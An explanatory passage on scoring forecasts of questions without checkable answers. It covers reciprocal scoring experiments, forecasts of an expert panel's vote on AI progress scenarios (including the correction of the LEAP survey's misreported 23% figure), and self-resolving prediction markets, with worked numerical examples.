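and she reports 0.81. After a "no", she reports 0.55 instead of 0.34. If Ben reasons the same way, his reports also move towards the middle, so Anna moves hers further. The end point is that both report their prior of 0.70 and reveal nothing about their tests.

If Ben instead belonged to a team that had pooled many independent tests, the team's forecast would be close to 1 if the capability were present and close to 0 if it weren't. Anna would then expect that forecast to average 0.95, which is her own probability that the capability is present. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information for a related reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so Anna can safely use the article.

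### Tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, people gave a median and four other percentiles. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three ways of winning a $100 prize. In the table, the control group's average error is set to 0, and lower numbers are better.

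| What the prize depended on | Typical error of the median forecast | Typical error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the median forecasts, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as predicting the results, and both worked better than a lottery. The difference on all five percentiles was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because Karger and colleagues measured the squared distance between each percentile and the result. A forecaster minimises the expected squared distance by entering her mean for all five percentiles, so the measure rewards her for hiding her uncertainty.

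The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can encourage as much care as scoring against real results, at least when people trust the panel. Participants had little reason to think that superforecasters would be wrong about the weather, and the superforecasters were much more accurate than the participants (−0.87 on the median forecasts). Someone who predicted the panel's forecasts well would usually have predicted the results well too. The experiment therefore gives little support for using the method where skilled groups disagree.

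A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how many American lives different pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues consider encouraging. But the payments rewarded agreement and both teams could read the same research, so they could have agreed without being accurate. The same approach could be used to estimate what would have happened if a government had delayed an AI model.

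The teams also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and US deaths had exceeded that by more than 200,000 before the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

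### Long-range questions in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for this approach. It also argues for testing how well people predict others' judgements of which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce existential risk.

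One of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050, and the experts gave it 45.5%. An expert who believed 45.5% but was paid to match the superforecasters' median would do best to report 20.5%. A superforecaster paid to match the experts would have to more than double her forecast. The sponsor's choice of target group can therefore affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge of AI does.

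A high reciprocal score on such a question shows that the forecaster knew what the other group thought. It is evidence of accuracy only if we already have reason to think the group's median is accurate. Near-term results give us little reason to think so, because participants' near-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

### Forecasting a panel's vote

The Bostrom question uses intersubjective resolution, which settles a question by what people will say. Using a panel instead of one philosopher makes the answer depend less on one person's opinion.

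In 2025, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform it. The scenarios also cover science, writing, robots and other work. The panel's organizers will ask panelists in December 2030 which scenario fits best, and they asked them to forecast what percentage would choose each one. On average, experts forecast 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress.

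The vote will be a published result, so the organisers can score forecasts of it with squared error. Under that rule, panelists do best by reporting the share they expect, whatever their priors. The vote will also reflect five more years of evidence about AI than a median of today's forecasts.

However, the share of panel votes for a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. Suppose Anna thinks the panel will usually recognise rapid progress when it happens. Ben doubts that progress will be rapid, but he expects the evidence to be ambiguous and the panel to lean towards calling it rapid anyway.

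| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rapid scenario fits best | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the panel choosing it if it does | 90% | 60% |
| Share of the panel choosing it if it doesn't | 15% | 60% |
| Expected share | 60% | 60% |
| Probability that most of the panel chooses it | 60% | about 100% |

Both forecasters answer 60%, so they will receive the same score whatever the vote is. If the vote is also 60%, both will have a perfect score, although one thought rapid progress was likely and the other thought it very unlikely.

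### The correction of the panel's results

The first version of the white paper, released in November 2025, misreported the average answer as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes three questions that the report had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario, and what share of the panel will choose it.

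To show the difference, titotal imagines a panel of 57 and an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. Under squared error, her best answer is

(0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 = 37%

titotal's own figure is 35%. An expert who had the same expectations about the panel but answered 23% would have to think rapid progress had almost no chance.

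The institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but we still don't know which question respondents thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question. We therefore can't safely interpret the 23% as either a probability of rapid progress or a forecast of the vote.

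The institute's staff defended asking about the panel on the grounds that nobody can objectively score a direct question about which scenario came true. They also pointed out, and titotal accepts, that the error affected one question in a long report. titotal suggests also asking people for their own probability, which would show what they believe and would have distinguished Anna from Ben. The organisers could still score the forecast of the vote.

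The vote depends on panelists giving honest opinions in 2030. The institute plans to encourage this with another score based on other people's reports, but hadn't chosen one when Murphy and colleagues wrote the paper. One candidate is choice matching, by Cvitanić and co-authors, in which each voter predicts how the votes will divide and is paid partly according to how well people who chose the same scenario predicted the division. Voters would then want to be grouped with people whose predictions they trust, who should be the people who share their views. The proof assumes that voters have a common prior about how many people hold each view.

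### When most panelists will agree that AGI exists

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

With this wording, respondents give a probability, which avoids the confusion between votes and chances. But the year they give is conditional on the panel ever agreeing. If one person gave both median answers, her probability of agreement by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, leaving a 60% chance that the panel would not have agreed by then.

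Agreement may also come before or after AGI. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2050, and that the chance of most panelists agreeing by then that it exists is 80% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. She should forecast agreement at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. A good score on this question would show that she had judged AI progress and the panel's standards correctly in combination, but she might have been wrong about both in ways that cancelled out.

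### Markets that settle on their last forecast

A prediction market normally needs an outcome to determine what it pays. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last trader's forecast instead:

1. The sponsor publishes an opening forecast.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and reports a new forecast.
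3. After every report, the market closes with a small probability.
4. When it closes, the last few traders receive a flat fee. The sponsor pays everyone else according to how much she moved the forecast towards the last one.

If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, she receives

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

This is Hanson's logarithmic market score, averaged as if the event had probability r. If Anna moves the forecast from 0.30 to 0.60, she gains 0.44 if the market ends at 0.80 and loses 0.31 if it ends at 0.20.

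Traders near the end receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person whose forecast determines their pay. Suppose the question is whether a model has a dangerous capability, everyone shares Anna's prior, and the market opens at 0.70. Anna runs a test, and it is positive. If the next trader is the last and has no evidence of his own, he will repeat her forecast. She then earns 0.20 by honestly reporting 0.95, but 0.27 by reporting 0.34, the forecast she would have made after a negative test. If the last trader has run his own independent test, she expects to earn 0.20 by reporting 0.95 and to lose 0.18 by reporting 0.34.

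Srinivasan and colleagues derive a number of later signals, k, that is enough to make honesty strictly best in general:

k > ln[ln(w) × (w − 1/w) / (8(τη(1 − η))²)] / (−ln(1 − δ))

Here η is the smallest probability of any signal, with or without the capability, and w = (1 − η)/η. 1 − δ measures how much the signals overlap in the two cases, and τ measures how differently any two signals should change a trader's belief. For Anna's tests, η = 0.1, 1 − δ = √(0.8 × 0.1) + √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.71, and τ = ln(0.8/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.9) = 3.58. The formula gives k > 9.1, so the last ten traders would receive the flat fee. To score 30 traders on average, the sponsor would close the market with probability 1/40 after each report.

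Honesty is then an equilibrium if traders care only about their expected payment, update by Bayes' rule and share a prior, and if all of this is common knowledge. Different signals must also lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones saw. The signals must be independent given the true answer, and none can be too weak or too strong.

The common prior matters because traders interpret each other's forecasts. Suppose Eva initially gives the capability a probability of 0.1 and raises it to 0.47 after a positive test. If she honestly lowers the market's forecast from 0.70 to 0.47, later traders may conclude that her test was negative. Independence matters because the last forecast has to be a good substitute for the truth. If all the later traders use a test with the same flaw, they will become almost certain of the same wrong answer, and a trader who noticed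 the flaw would earn more by predicting their mistake.

Both conditions are hard to meet for a question about 2100. Traders have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how to interpret them. Suppose the market is at 10%, and Anna moves it to 30%, which is what she believes. She loses 0.12 if later traders move it back to 10%. If she expects that, she should leave the market at 10%, just as she should report 10% under reciprocal scoring.

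The market does have one advantage over reciprocal scoring. If everybody repeats the same number without research, every scored trader after the first earns nothing, whereas two groups that agree on a number under reciprocal scoring receive the full reward. A sponsor with enough trusted evaluators could also have them trade last, so that earlier traders would know that honest people will determine their pay.

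A trader scores highly by moving the forecast towards its final value. If the conditions hold, the last forecast combines everyone's evidence, so a high score is also evidence of accuracy. If later traders mostly contribute their priors, a high scorer may only have guessed what those priors would be. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on questions with and without known answers. Researchers could start by running such a market on a benchmark result due in a few months, paying traders by the last forecast, and then checking whether scoring them against the published result gives the same ranking.
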